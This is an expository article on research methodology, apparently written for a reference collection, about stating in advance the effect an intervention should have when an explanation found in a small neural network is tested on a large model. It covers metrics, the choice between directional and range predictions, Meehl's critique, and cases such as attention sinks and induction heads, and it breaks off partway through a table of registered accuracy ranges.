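# Specifying in Advance What Effect an Intervention Should Have on a Large Model

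## Why the expected effect has to be stated before the test

Researchers who study neural networks often work out why a behaviour occurs in a small model, where experiments are easier to run, and then test the explanation on a large one. They make a deliberate change to the large model, called an intervention, that should alter the behaviour if the explanation is right. Specifying the expected effect in advance means writing down, before intervening, how much the behaviour should change and what result would count against the explanation.

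Researchers use small models because large ones are expensive to train. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that training a leading language model now takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. At that size, developers can often train a model only once, so hardly anyone can answer a question about such a model by training it several times with and without some change.

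### Basic concepts

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. Training sets the parameters' values. A model's size is its parameter count, so a 7B model has seven billion parameters.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, usually measured in floating point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For language models, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule c = 6pd, where c is compute, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If the data grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size. By the paper's calculation, one run at 1B parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

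Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and training reduces it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives about 0.69.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes in turning an input into an output. They change with the input, while the parameters of a finished model stay the same.

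A random seed determines the starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in seed end up slightly different. For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in final loss between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, nine seeds at each of five model sizes. Most behaved alike, but a few were outliers.

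Some interventions act during training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, briefly trained models on strings of matching brackets before training them on ordinary text, a procedure called pre-pretraining. Other interventions, most commonly activation steering, act while the finished model runs and leave its parameters unchanged. In the method that *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes as the most widely used, researchers feed the model two contrasting sets of prompts, take the difference between the average activations, and use that difference, the steering vector, to push the model's activations towards a concept. Researchers can run the same model with and without steering, but a training-time intervention requires a second trained model, which adds seed noise to the comparison.

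### The logic of the transfer test

The test starts from a small-model explanation, an account of some behaviour that researchers worked out in a toy or small model. Such an account usually names an internal quantity, the mediator, through which the cause acts. If the same cause operates in the large model, the target model, then a certain change to it should shift the behaviour by a certain amount. Researchers make the change and measure the shift. König and colleagues write the quantity they are after as

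τ = E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)]

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) the outcome without it, and E the average over uncontrolled variation such as seeds.

An intervention found in a small model may not have the same effect in a larger one. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should release small versions of their models, is optimistic that it will. Internal representations grow more alike as models grow, it argues, so an intervention found in a 1B model should keep steering the same concepts at 70B. König and colleagues are more cautious. They cite cases where small models predicted large ones well and others where prediction failed, often because some other part of the training had also changed. They think no number of small-model experiments can show that a result carries over, so somebody has to run the experiment at the larger size. The argument in *Position* is best read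 as a reason to predict the same effect in the larger model, which still has to be tested.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. They studied runs that diverge, meaning that the loss climbs and training fails. Their mediator was the largest attention logit, the highest of the raw scores that set how strongly each token draws on the others. Every run in which it passed 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to its growth with model size, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size up. They then trained a 4.8B model at that learning rate. It diverged, and its largest attention logit was close to the value on the curve. The prediction would have been wrong if the model had trained stably or if the logit had been far from the curve. They predicted a failure rather than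 the benefit of a remedy, but the reasoning is the same.

### An invented case

Suppose a large model scores 50% on a set of questions and a reference model scores 70%. An explanation based on a small model attributes the 20-point gap to a single cause and implies that removing it will close 80% of the gap, raising the score by 16 points to 66%. The researchers make the change and the score rises by 7 points, to 57%. They write in their paper that "the intervention works at scale", although it closed 35% of the gap rather than the predicted 80%.

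The sentence is true but incomplete. The improvement was less than half of what was predicted, and a reader who never saw the 80% figure has no way to know this.

The effect size is how much difference the intervention makes, here 7 points or 35% of the gap. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), for example, reports that steering moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 to 0.144.

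Suppose the interval in the invented case runs from 27% to 43% of the gap. It excludes zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It also excludes 80% by a wide margin, so noise is equally unlikely to explain the shortfall. A paper that reports only a "statistically significant improvement" omits the shortfall. A partial effect is a result like this one, which is real and in the predicted direction but short of the range fixed in advance.

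Noise limits how narrow the interval can be. With the seed-to-seed spread of 0.008 given above, two single runs with no true difference would differ in loss by up to about 0.023 95% of the time. Averaging five runs on each side reduces that to about 0.010. Benchmark scores also vary within a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1B model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of its training. A one-point difference on that benchmark could therefore be noise, while a seven-point difference would be well outside that range.

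### What a 35% result is compatible with

The explanation may be partly right, in that the cause it names exists in the target model but accounts for less of the behaviour there. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found this kind of decline in language models that repeat a tool call which has just failed. The effect behind the repetition shrank steadily with model size in every family tested, and so did the benefit of the remedies. A figure taken from the smallest model would therefore have been too high for a larger one. The largest model tested had 1.7B parameters, and the paper does not estimate where, or whether, the benefit reaches zero.

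There may also be a second mechanism. It might cause the other 65% of the gap and be unaffected by the intervention. It would be more damaging if the intervention closed the 35% through a mechanism the explanation doesn't mention, because the explanation would then be wrong even though the intervention helps.

Something similar happened with pre-pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that a 1B model trained first on brackets reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens, and they attributed this to the hierarchical structure that brackets share with grammar. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the method on models up to 7B. It still helped. On one training mixture, average benchmark scores rose by 1.3 points at 3B and by 0.6 at 7B. The evidence for the grammatical explanation was weaker. Across twelve combinations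 of model size and training data, scores on a test of grammatical judgement rose by more than their own fluctuation in only one, while scores on a test of retrieving a list of nouns from earlier in the text did so in seven. A synthetic task with no grammar in it, which required looking up an earlier position in the sequence, helped about as much as the brackets did.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the models learn long-range retrieval. But they based this explanation on the same results it explains, and at 7B the retrieval score barely changed at three of the four points where they measured it, so the explanation still needs a separate test. If they had measured only the benchmark average, they could fairly have reported that pre-pretraining works at scale, and the improvement would still have been attributed to grammar. Steering has a similar problem. *On the Non-Identifiability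 of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour, so changing the behaviour can't establish that a particular vector represents a particular concept.

The dose, or strength of the intervention, may have been wrong. In models with 160 million parameters, Hu and colleagues found that bracket training helps up to a point and then does harm. The best duration was 500 steps for one bracket language and about 1,000 for another. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 500 steps at every model size, so the wrong dose could explain part of the fall from 1.3 points to 0.6. They suggest that another contributor was the 7B model seeing only about 11 tokens of text per parameter, compared with 33 for the 3B model. Steering strengths are no easier to transfer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*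 (2026) shows that the same coefficient turns and stretches activations by different amounts, depending on where each token's activations started.

The prediction itself may also be wrong, because the 80% came from small models, which are hard to tune. Lourie and colleagues could not see the regular relation between size and loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 the relation was accurate. They also found that small sampling errors grow when researchers extend a fitted curve far beyond the data. A miss of 45 percentage points might therefore come from a poor estimate from the small models.

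Finally, the improvement may be a generic effect of disturbing the model. Extra training steps, or a push to the activations in any direction, might have raised the score as much. *How Far Can You Steer?* tests for this with three sets of comparison vectors, one matched in length to the real steering vectors. All three had effects near zero. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave some models the same 500 extra steps on ordinary text, and average scores changed by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the three sizes. The researchers in the invented case ran no such comparison. If a meaningless change of equal strength had raised the score by 3 points, the explanation could account for only 4 of the 16 points predicted.

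### Why the order matters

Each of these readings calls for a different next step, and once the result is in, researchers are free to choose the most favourable one, such as "the explanation is partly right". *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses the general habit, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), and stresses that people can do it unintentionally. An expectation that was never written down shifts towards the result. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that presenting hypotheses formed this way as predictions leads to overconfidence, and notes that AI research venues do not require authors to register their predictions.

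"Works at scale" would have fit a result of 10%, 35% or 80% equally well, so it is nearly useless as a test of the explanation, though it may be enough for other purposes. Heineman and colleagues distinguish two uses of small models: choosing the better of two options for a large model, where only the ranking has to carry over, and predicting the large model's score, where the size of the error matters. An engineer deciding whether to adopt the intervention is choosing between options and may be happy with a gain of 7 points. Someone testing the explanation is closer to predicting a score, and must take care over how to express the error. The predicted score of 66% misses the actual 57% by 16% of its value, which sounds tolerable, but the same 9-point error is 129% of the actual gain, which was 7 points instead of the predicted 16.

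Writing down a number beforehand removes most of this freedom. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, recorded a predicted value of 0.435, a tolerance of 0.03 and the criteria for judging the prediction before data collection. A result of 0.30 would have been a miss. In the invented case, a recorded range of, say, 65% to 95% would have clearly excluded 35%, and a rule agreed beforehand would have determined the verdict.

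Before the intervention reaches the target model, then, its authors need to fix:

1. the measure, meaning the outcome they will record and, where possible, the mediator as well;
2. the form of the prediction, whether a direction, a range or a single value;
3. the dose, in a unit that allows comparison between models;
4. the change in the effect that they expect as models grow;
5. the matched controls, interventions of equal strength or cost that lack the ingredient the explanation depends on;
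6. the side-effect budget, the largest loss on other abilities that they will accept;
7. the verdict rule, which sorts possible results into confirmed, partly met, refuted and left open;
8. the registration, a time-stamped record of all this, with a procedure for departures from the plan.

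## Choosing what to measure in the large model

Researchers should use a small-model explanation to make at least three predictions about the target model: one about the mediator, one about the behaviour, and one about something that should stay the same.

### Three predictions from one explanation

In the divergence study by Wortsman and colleagues, training failed whenever the largest attention logit passed 10,000. Suppose another team wants to test whether adding a component that holds the logits down prevents divergence in a larger model. The mediator prediction is that the largest logit stays well below 10,000. The behaviour prediction is that training stays stable at learning rates where the unmodified model diverges.

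The third prediction is that the component will hardly change the final loss at low learning rates, because the logits never come near 10,000 there and the component has nothing to prevent. If the loss improves, the component has some effect that the explanation leaves out. Unlike a side-effect budget, which only limits how much worse the loss can get, this prediction also fails if the loss gets noticeably better.

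The mediator and the behaviour can each move or fail to move, which gives four possible results.

| Mediator | Behaviour | In the example | Bearing on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Moved | Logits stay low and training is stable | Fits the explanation, though the intervention may have changed the two separately |
| Moved | Did not move | Logits stay low but training diverges | The mediator does not control the behaviour in the target model, or a second cause is enough by itself |
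| Did not move | Moved | Logits pass 10,000 but training is stable | The intervention works by another route, which is evidence against the explanation |
| Did not move | Did not move | Logits pass 10,000 and training diverges | The intervention did not take hold, so the link from mediator to behaviour remains untested |

The size of the mediator's change matters as well. In the invented case of the previous section, the score rose by 7 points instead of 16, or 44% of the predicted gain. If the mediator also moved by 44% of the predicted amount, the intervention was most likely too weak. If the mediator moved by the full amount, the intervention was strong enough, and the mediator accounts for less of the behaviour than it did in the small model. This reasoning assumes that behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the mediator, which researchers can check in the small model first.

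### Zoology and the share of the gap closed

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) studied why some alternatives to attention that use less compute predict text less well. Attention is the standard way for a language model to combine information from different tokens, and it computes its mixing weights from the input. Gated convolutions, one of these alternatives, mix tokens with filters that stay fixed after training, then multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. The main comparison covered models from 70M to 360M parameters, which are tiny by present standards, but the paper's way of dividing up the gap in prediction quality is still useful.

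The team suspected associative recall, the ability to look up something from earlier in the same text. A model that has read "Marta Kowalska" once should expect "Kowalska" when "Marta" appears again. To find such cases in ordinary text, the team marked every token that completed a repeated pair, leaving out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorised those. The marked tokens made up 6.4% of the total. The share of the gap that they account for is

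share = (loss gap on the marked tokens × number of marked tokens) / (loss gap on all tokens × number of all tokens)

At about 360M parameters, a gated convolution called H3 had a loss of 1.57 on marked tokens, against 0.69 for attention. Marked tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens, so this difference of 0.88 contributed 0.056 to the overall gap of 0.09. That is about 63% of the gap, or 65.8% when calculated from unrounded figures. The average share across the gated convolutions was 82%.

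The small-model explanation came from two-layer models trained on a synthetic recall task. Attention models solved it with internal vectors of 64 numbers at every sequence length tested, while gated convolutions needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. An older version of the task, with one query per sequence, had shown no difference between the architectures. The team concluded that how a model mixes information across tokens has to depend on the input. They then added three attention layers to a simple gated convolution model and applied attention only at tokens that had already appeared in the text.

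At 360M parameters, the loss on marked tokens fell from 1.79 to 0.86. The attention model's loss was 0.69, so the change closed

(1.79 − 0.86) / (1.79 − 0.69) = 85%

of the gap on those tokens. In a second set of models, at about 150M, the same calculation gives 84%. The two results look much less alike in perplexity, a common measure equal to *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity on the marked tokens fell by 6.0 in the smaller model and by 3.6 in the larger one. A prediction of "a fall of 6 points", taken from the smaller model, would have failed at the larger size even though the remedy repaired the same fraction of the deficit.

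The main reason to predict a share of the gap is that it means the same thing at any model size, with 0% meaning no change and 100% meaning parity with the reference model. It also connects the behaviour to the mechanism, because repairing a mechanism can close at most the share of the gap that it accounts for. In the 360M gated convolution that the team modified, the marked tokens accounted for about 46% of the gap, so closing 85% of that part should close about 39% of the whole.

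It actually closed 93%. The loss on all the other tokens fell too, from 2.44 to 2.35, slightly below the attention model's 2.36. Someone who had predicted no change on those tokens would have had to count this against the explanation, or at least against the way of marking tokens. Arora and colleagues point out that models also recall looser matches, such as synonyms, which a rule based on exact repetition misses. The attention layers could help with those, but also with things unrelated to recall. A comparison set is useful only if the mechanism cannot affect it.

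The unit needs a precise definition, because the 85% becomes 91% when computed from perplexity instead of loss. The 97.4% in the paper's abstract matches the gap in overall perplexity at the smaller size. A share of the gap is also unreliable when the gap is small. RWKV, one of the gated convolutions, trailed attention by less than 0.04 in loss at 360M, and chance differences between two training runs could account for much of that. The gain also may not come from the ingredient that matters. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens closed 35% of the gap on marked tokens in the smaller model and none of it in the larger.

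### Attention sinks and their separate parts

Some behaviours have several parts, and an intervention may remove one while leaving the others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied three oddities that usually occur together in language models, typically at the first token of a text. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention whatever its content. In a value-state drain, that token passes on almost nothing when other tokens attend to it. In a residual-state peak, the model's running representation of the token grows far larger than those of other tokens.

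Guo and colleagues reproduced all three in models of one to three layers. In their toy task, each character usually depends only on the one before it, but after any of three trigger characters, the model has to copy the character before the trigger. An attention head, one of the parallel units that perform attention, did the copying. No copying was needed at other characters, but the standard softmax function forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so the head put its weight on the start marker, which passed on almost nothing. They call such a head active at the triggers and dormant elsewhere.

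Replacing softmax with ReLU, which lets all the weights be zero, removed the sinks, drains and peaks. Replacing the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the parameters, with the simpler SGD removed the peaks but left the sinks. A team that measured only the peaks would have concluded that both training changes fixed the whole problem.

The researchers tested only some of these findings in large models. In Llama 2 7B, they found a head that was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. When they set its output to zero, the loss rose markedly on code and barely changed on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result is a good example of predicting no change, since the prediction follows directly from the claim that the head is dormant there. The researchers also tracked the three oddities over time in OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The drains, the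 growth of the peaks and the near-equal attention scores on the sink matched the toy task. They marked a fourth prediction, that the sink's score advantage would grow logarithmically, as inconclusive. They tried ReLU and SGD only on the toy task, and suggested that similar changes might work in large models.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, came closer to testing this at scale. They trained 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They mainly varied normalisation, the step that rescales activations, rather than the optimiser.

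| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra step after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra step, with input rescaling only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Element-wise function instead | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The sink ratio measures how common sinks are. Peaks shrank by 86% to 98%, while sinks stayed about as common or became more common. The separation between peaks and sinks that Guo and colleagues saw on the toy task therefore also exists at 7B, although a different change produced it there. If an explanation names peaks as the mediator of sinks, these results belong in the second row of the earlier table, where the mediator changes but the behaviour does not.

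They also seem to conflict with another toy result. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer of a trained small model, which removed the peak, the sink in the next attention layer also disappeared. But a trained model has to run with the parameters it has, while a model that trains without peaks can develop another way to form sinks, as Sun and colleagues report theirs did. The prediction should specify whether it applies to removing peaks from a trained model or to training a model without them.

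Training length also affects these measures. When Sun and colleagues doubled the standard model's training data without any intervention, the sink ratio rose to 63.3% and the largest activation fell to 1,848. The baseline for a mediator therefore needs the same amount of training as the modified model.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model can solve a similar trigger task almost perfectly only by placing nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position, so finding no sink in one chosen head of a large model wouldn't contradict it. These experiments also used small models, but Guo and colleagues cite a separate study in which replacing softmax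 with another function prevented sinks in models of up to 1B parameters.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) showed that sinks can have two functions. Some let a head do nothing, as in the toy task of Guo and colleagues, while others collect information and distribute it to every position. The attention patterns look the same, but the sink's value vector, the content it passes on, is close to zero in the first kind and of ordinary size in the second. For language models, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) likewise concludes that no single mechanism produces all sinks.

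Fesser and colleagues then trained large vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. Gates that let a head switch off its own output reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but raised distributing sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The gates would have seemed to solve the problem if only do-nothing sinks were counted, and to worsen it if all sinks were counted together. Fewer sinks also did not mean a better model. Another variant gave the model a separate route for shared information and penalised sharing through attention. This cut distributing sinks to 0.04 per image, the fewest of any model, but accuracy on an image classification test fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, and results on two other tests also got worse.

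### Canon layers and the limits of a benchmark

Canon layers show how well a synthetic task can predict the gain from an architectural change. A Canon layer gives each token a weighted sum of its own representation and those of the three tokens before it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced the layers in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which compared architectures on five synthetic tasks, such as following a chain of links or doing arithmetic without written steps. In those tests, the layers let models follow chains two to four times as long and helped gated linear attention, a simple design, match more elaborate ones.

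Ordinary training at 1.3B parameters and 100 billion tokens showed almost none of this. Benchmark scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs by chance, which was more than most of the differences between architectures. A test of Canon layers at this scale would have given a null result. Part 4.2, also by Allen-Zhu (2025), repeated the comparison with 64 training runs at 1.3B to 8B parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In all four settings with standard Transformers, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average over 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. With the layers added, gated linear attention came within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet, one of the more elaborate designs, as expected from the synthetic tasks.

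Results on the synthetic tasks predicted which design would win, but not by how much. At 8B, Canon layers raised the average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6% to 62.4%. That score moves by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints of a single run, so comparing two final scores would have been weak evidence. Allen-Zhu instead compared the full training curves and found that the models with Canon layers reached the other models' final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The figure was 32% at 3B and, with the same trillion tokens, 25% at 1.3B. Like the share of the gap closed, the percentage of tokens saved can be compared across model sizes. But nobody had predicted the saving, and Allen-Zhu lists it among the new results. The comparison also combined Canon layers with a change to how the model encodes position, so the saving is the effect of both changes together.

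One prediction failed. Part 4.1 concluded that the layers never hurt performance, but at 1.3B they lowered the MMLU score of Mamba2, another alternative to attention, by 2 to 3 points throughout the second half of training.

The claim about longer chains remains untested in ordinary models because they can't yet do the shortest chain. Given three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", a model has to complete Bob's year without writing out any steps. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The 8B Transformers reached about 50% with no other text, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 unrelated tokens were added. An intervention can't show a benefit on a test where both the modified and unmodified models are guessing. Before adopting a test, researchers should check that the unmodified target model scores clearly above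 chance and clearly below the maximum.

### A metric that can show the effect

Pass-or-fail scoring creates a similar problem on harder tests. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the rest. The whole answer is right about 0.1% of the time. If an intervention raises the probability to 0.6, the loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.51, a large improvement, but the pass rate rises only to 0.6%. On a test of 500 questions, the expected number of correct answers rises from about 0.5 to 3. The same intervention would look much more effective in a stronger model, where a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 takes the pass rate from 20% to 60%.

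Heineman and colleagues propose comparing metrics by their ratio of signal to noise before relying on them. Signal is the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of a single run, also divided by the average. Across benchmarks, the ratio predicted whether small models would rank training datasets in the same order as 1B models, with a correlation of 0.79, while signal and noise were each weak predictors on their own.

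Changing the metric often improved the ratio greatly. The continuous score, bits per byte, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

| Benchmark | Ratio, pass or fail | Ratio, bits per byte | Rankings that held, pass or fail | Rankings that held, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
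| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

The last two columns give the share of pairs that 150M models ranked in the same order as 1B models. With pass-or-fail scores, the small models ranked pairs no better than chance on the two mathematics tests. Using bits per byte reduced the error in predicting a 13B model's score on 73% of benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

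For testing an intervention, the signal in the signal-to-noise ratio should be the predicted effect, and the noise should be the target model's. Heineman and colleagues measured signal across models trained on 25 different datasets, but a benchmark that separates datasets well may be insensitive to the mechanism being tested. They suggest that the target's noise limits how small the prediction error can be, so a predicted range narrower than that noise is more precise than the measurement can support. Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces the noise with little extra compute. In their tests, it cut the error in predicting the 13B model's GSM8K score, measured in bits per byte, from 7.5% to 3.9%.

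A continuous score can still hide an effect by averaging over too much text. On a slice like the one in *Zoology*, which holds 6.4% of tokens, a fall of 0.5 in loss lowers the overall loss by only 0.03. Benchmark averages can hide a weakness in a similar way. The linear models in Part 4.2 matched or beat Transformers on the 13 benchmarks but were unreliable at retrieving a birth year from a text of about 500 tokens. The best primary measure is therefore usually a continuous score on the cases where the mechanism should matter, reported with the pass rate. If the probability of correct answers rises but the pass rate stays the same, the intervention has changed the model's predictions but not yet what a user would see.

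## Predicting a direction, a range or a value

A directional prediction gives only the sign of a change, such as a rise in a score. A range prediction gives limits, such as a rise of 13 to 19 points, and a point prediction gives a single value, such as a rise of 16 points. In the invented case of the 20-point gap, the observed rise of 7 points fits the directional prediction but not the other two.

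### How often a false explanation passes

The classic argument against directional predictions comes from psychology. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) started from the claim that almost nothing has an effect of exactly zero. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, Meehl and David Lykken found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking.

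Meehl then imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another, and pairing them at random. A theory with no connection to its experiment still predicts the right direction half the time. Imprecise experiments miss many real differences, so worthless theories succeed less than half the time. As measurement improves, experiments detect more of these differences, and the success rate rises towards 50%. Physicists usually predict a number, so better measurement makes their tests harder to pass by narrowing the range of results that agree with the theory.

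Suppose that interventions unrelated to an explanation have true effects that are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the chance that such an intervention passes each of three tests: an estimate significantly above zero, an estimate between 4 and 8 points, and an estimate statistically compatible with exactly 6 points.

| Standard error of the measurement | Above zero | Between 4 and 8 points | Compatible with 6 points |
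|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8% | 14% | 49% |
| 1 point | 27% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.3 points | 42% | 9% | 2% |

The point prediction is the easiest to pass when the measurement is noisiest, because any estimate between about 0 and 12 points is compatible with it. When the measurement is precise, the point prediction is the hardest to pass and the directional prediction is by far the easiest.

No explanation is exactly right, so even a very good one will fail to predict an exact value if the measurement is precise enough. Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide beforehand how close a result must be to the predicted value. A value with a tolerance is a range, so for most tests on large models the practical choice is between predicting a direction and predicting a range.

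Meehl conceded that the argument is less convincing for true experiments, in which the investigator assigns treatments at random, though he thought it still held. Interventions on neural networks are experiments, and some meaningless ones do very little, like the comparison vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?*. But researchers can run a trained model on enough text to detect even a trivial effect. The figure of one half also assumes that both directions are equally likely. Random damage to a trained network usually makes it worse, so a prediction that removing a component will lower the score passes by luck more than half the time.

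### Meehl's index

Meehl later proposed a score that rewards precision as well as accuracy. Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, argued for judging an error against the *Spielraum*, the range of values that seemed plausible beforehand. A forecast of rain at some point in April impresses nobody, but a correct forecast of the millimetres on each of five days would. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the index as

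index = (1 − D/S) × (1 − T/S)

where S is the width of the plausible range and T the width of the predicted range. D is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the predicted range, or zero if the result lies inside. The first factor measures closeness and the second measures narrowness.

In the invented case, the researchers predict that the intervention will close 65% to 95% of the gap, and it closes 35%. If anything from −100% to 100% was plausible, then S is 200, T is 30 and D is 30, so the index is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. A result inside the predicted range would have scored 0.85. A correct directional prediction scores 0.50, because half of all plausible results would match it.

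The failed range prediction therefore scores higher on the index than a successful prediction of direction. Meehl wanted near misses of risky predictions to count in a theory's favour, but 35% is hardly a near miss, and an intervention that closed none of the gap would still score 0.57. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found in simulations that the precision of a prediction affects the index far more than its accuracy does. The score also depends on the range of outcomes considered plausible. If that range were only 0% to 100%, the same miss would score 0.49. The index is useful for comparing how risky two predictions are, but using it to judge a single test would make a partial effect look like a success.

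### When a direction is enough

Some explanations yield a number, as when Wortsman and colleagues extended a curve to predict that a 4.8B model would diverge. Many do not, and Meehl warned in 1967 against rushing to build theories precise enough to make point predictions. If a team predicts 80% but that figure does not follow from its explanation, a different result discredits only the guess, not the explanation.

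Witte, Stanciu and Zenker (2022) argue in *Predicted as observed?* that a theory must predict a specific value, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the predicted average agrees with the observed one. That demand is fair when the claim is about an average. But an explanation may instead imply that a behaviour will appear where it was absent, or that one design will outperform another, and researchers can check both without a predicted value. Meehl (1978) recommended predicting ranges, orderings and the shapes of curves when a theory cannot supply a value.

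Several directions together can also make a demanding test. Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, defended this answer to Meehl, pointing out that a typical study lets a theory make more than one directional prediction. If each of four independent directions has a 50% chance of being right by luck, the chance that all four are right is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

or 1 in 16. Predicting the complete order of four conditions is a little harder, since only one of the 24 possible orders is correct, a chance of 4.2%.

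Real outcomes are seldom independent. Four benchmark scores come from the same trained model, and anything that makes the model better in general raises all of them. If the four changes are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, all four rise by luck 20% of the time. With the same correlation, the chance that two named scores rise while the other two fall is only 3.3%. A team that predicted only improvements would need to predict 29 of them to have an equally low chance of being right by luck. Researchers whose explanation implies that some scores will fall, as well as that others will rise, should include the falls in their prediction.

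### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) ran a good directional test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined in-context learning as a language model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appears during a short period early in training, and the change is visible as a bump in the loss curve.

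They attributed the improvement to induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely as the next token. This normally takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, and the second uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier A. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to do the first step, and ordinary one-layer models don't show this jump.

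The experiment built the first step into the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token before it. In the smeared-key version, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion that the head learns. A single head can then find tokens that came after A.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement, and deeper models might show it sooner than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did show the sudden improvement, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual.

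Neither prediction included a number, but they would have been hard to meet if the explanation were false. The one-layer models had to gain an ability they normally lack, and the deeper models had to gain it sooner. The alternative about timing also specified in advance what a partial effect would look like, which few directional predictions do.

Olsson and colleagues drew only limited conclusions about large models. The experiment identified induction heads as the minimal mechanism for the jump, but larger models may have other mechanisms, and the mechanism may change later in training. Across all their experiments, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Because "most" is a claim about quantity, they would have needed to predict how much of the ability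 an intervention should add or remove to test it in a large model.

### Twelve registered ranges

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, registered numerical predictions. The study used function vectors, which are steering vectors made by contrasting prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving the plural of a word, with prompts that contain none. Adding such a vector should make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

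Before running any experiments, Nadaf recorded an expected accuracy range for each of twelve tasks. Nadaf then tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results on six of the tasks show how well the ranges predicted accuracy.

| Task | Registered range | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.823–0.982 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.845–1.000 |
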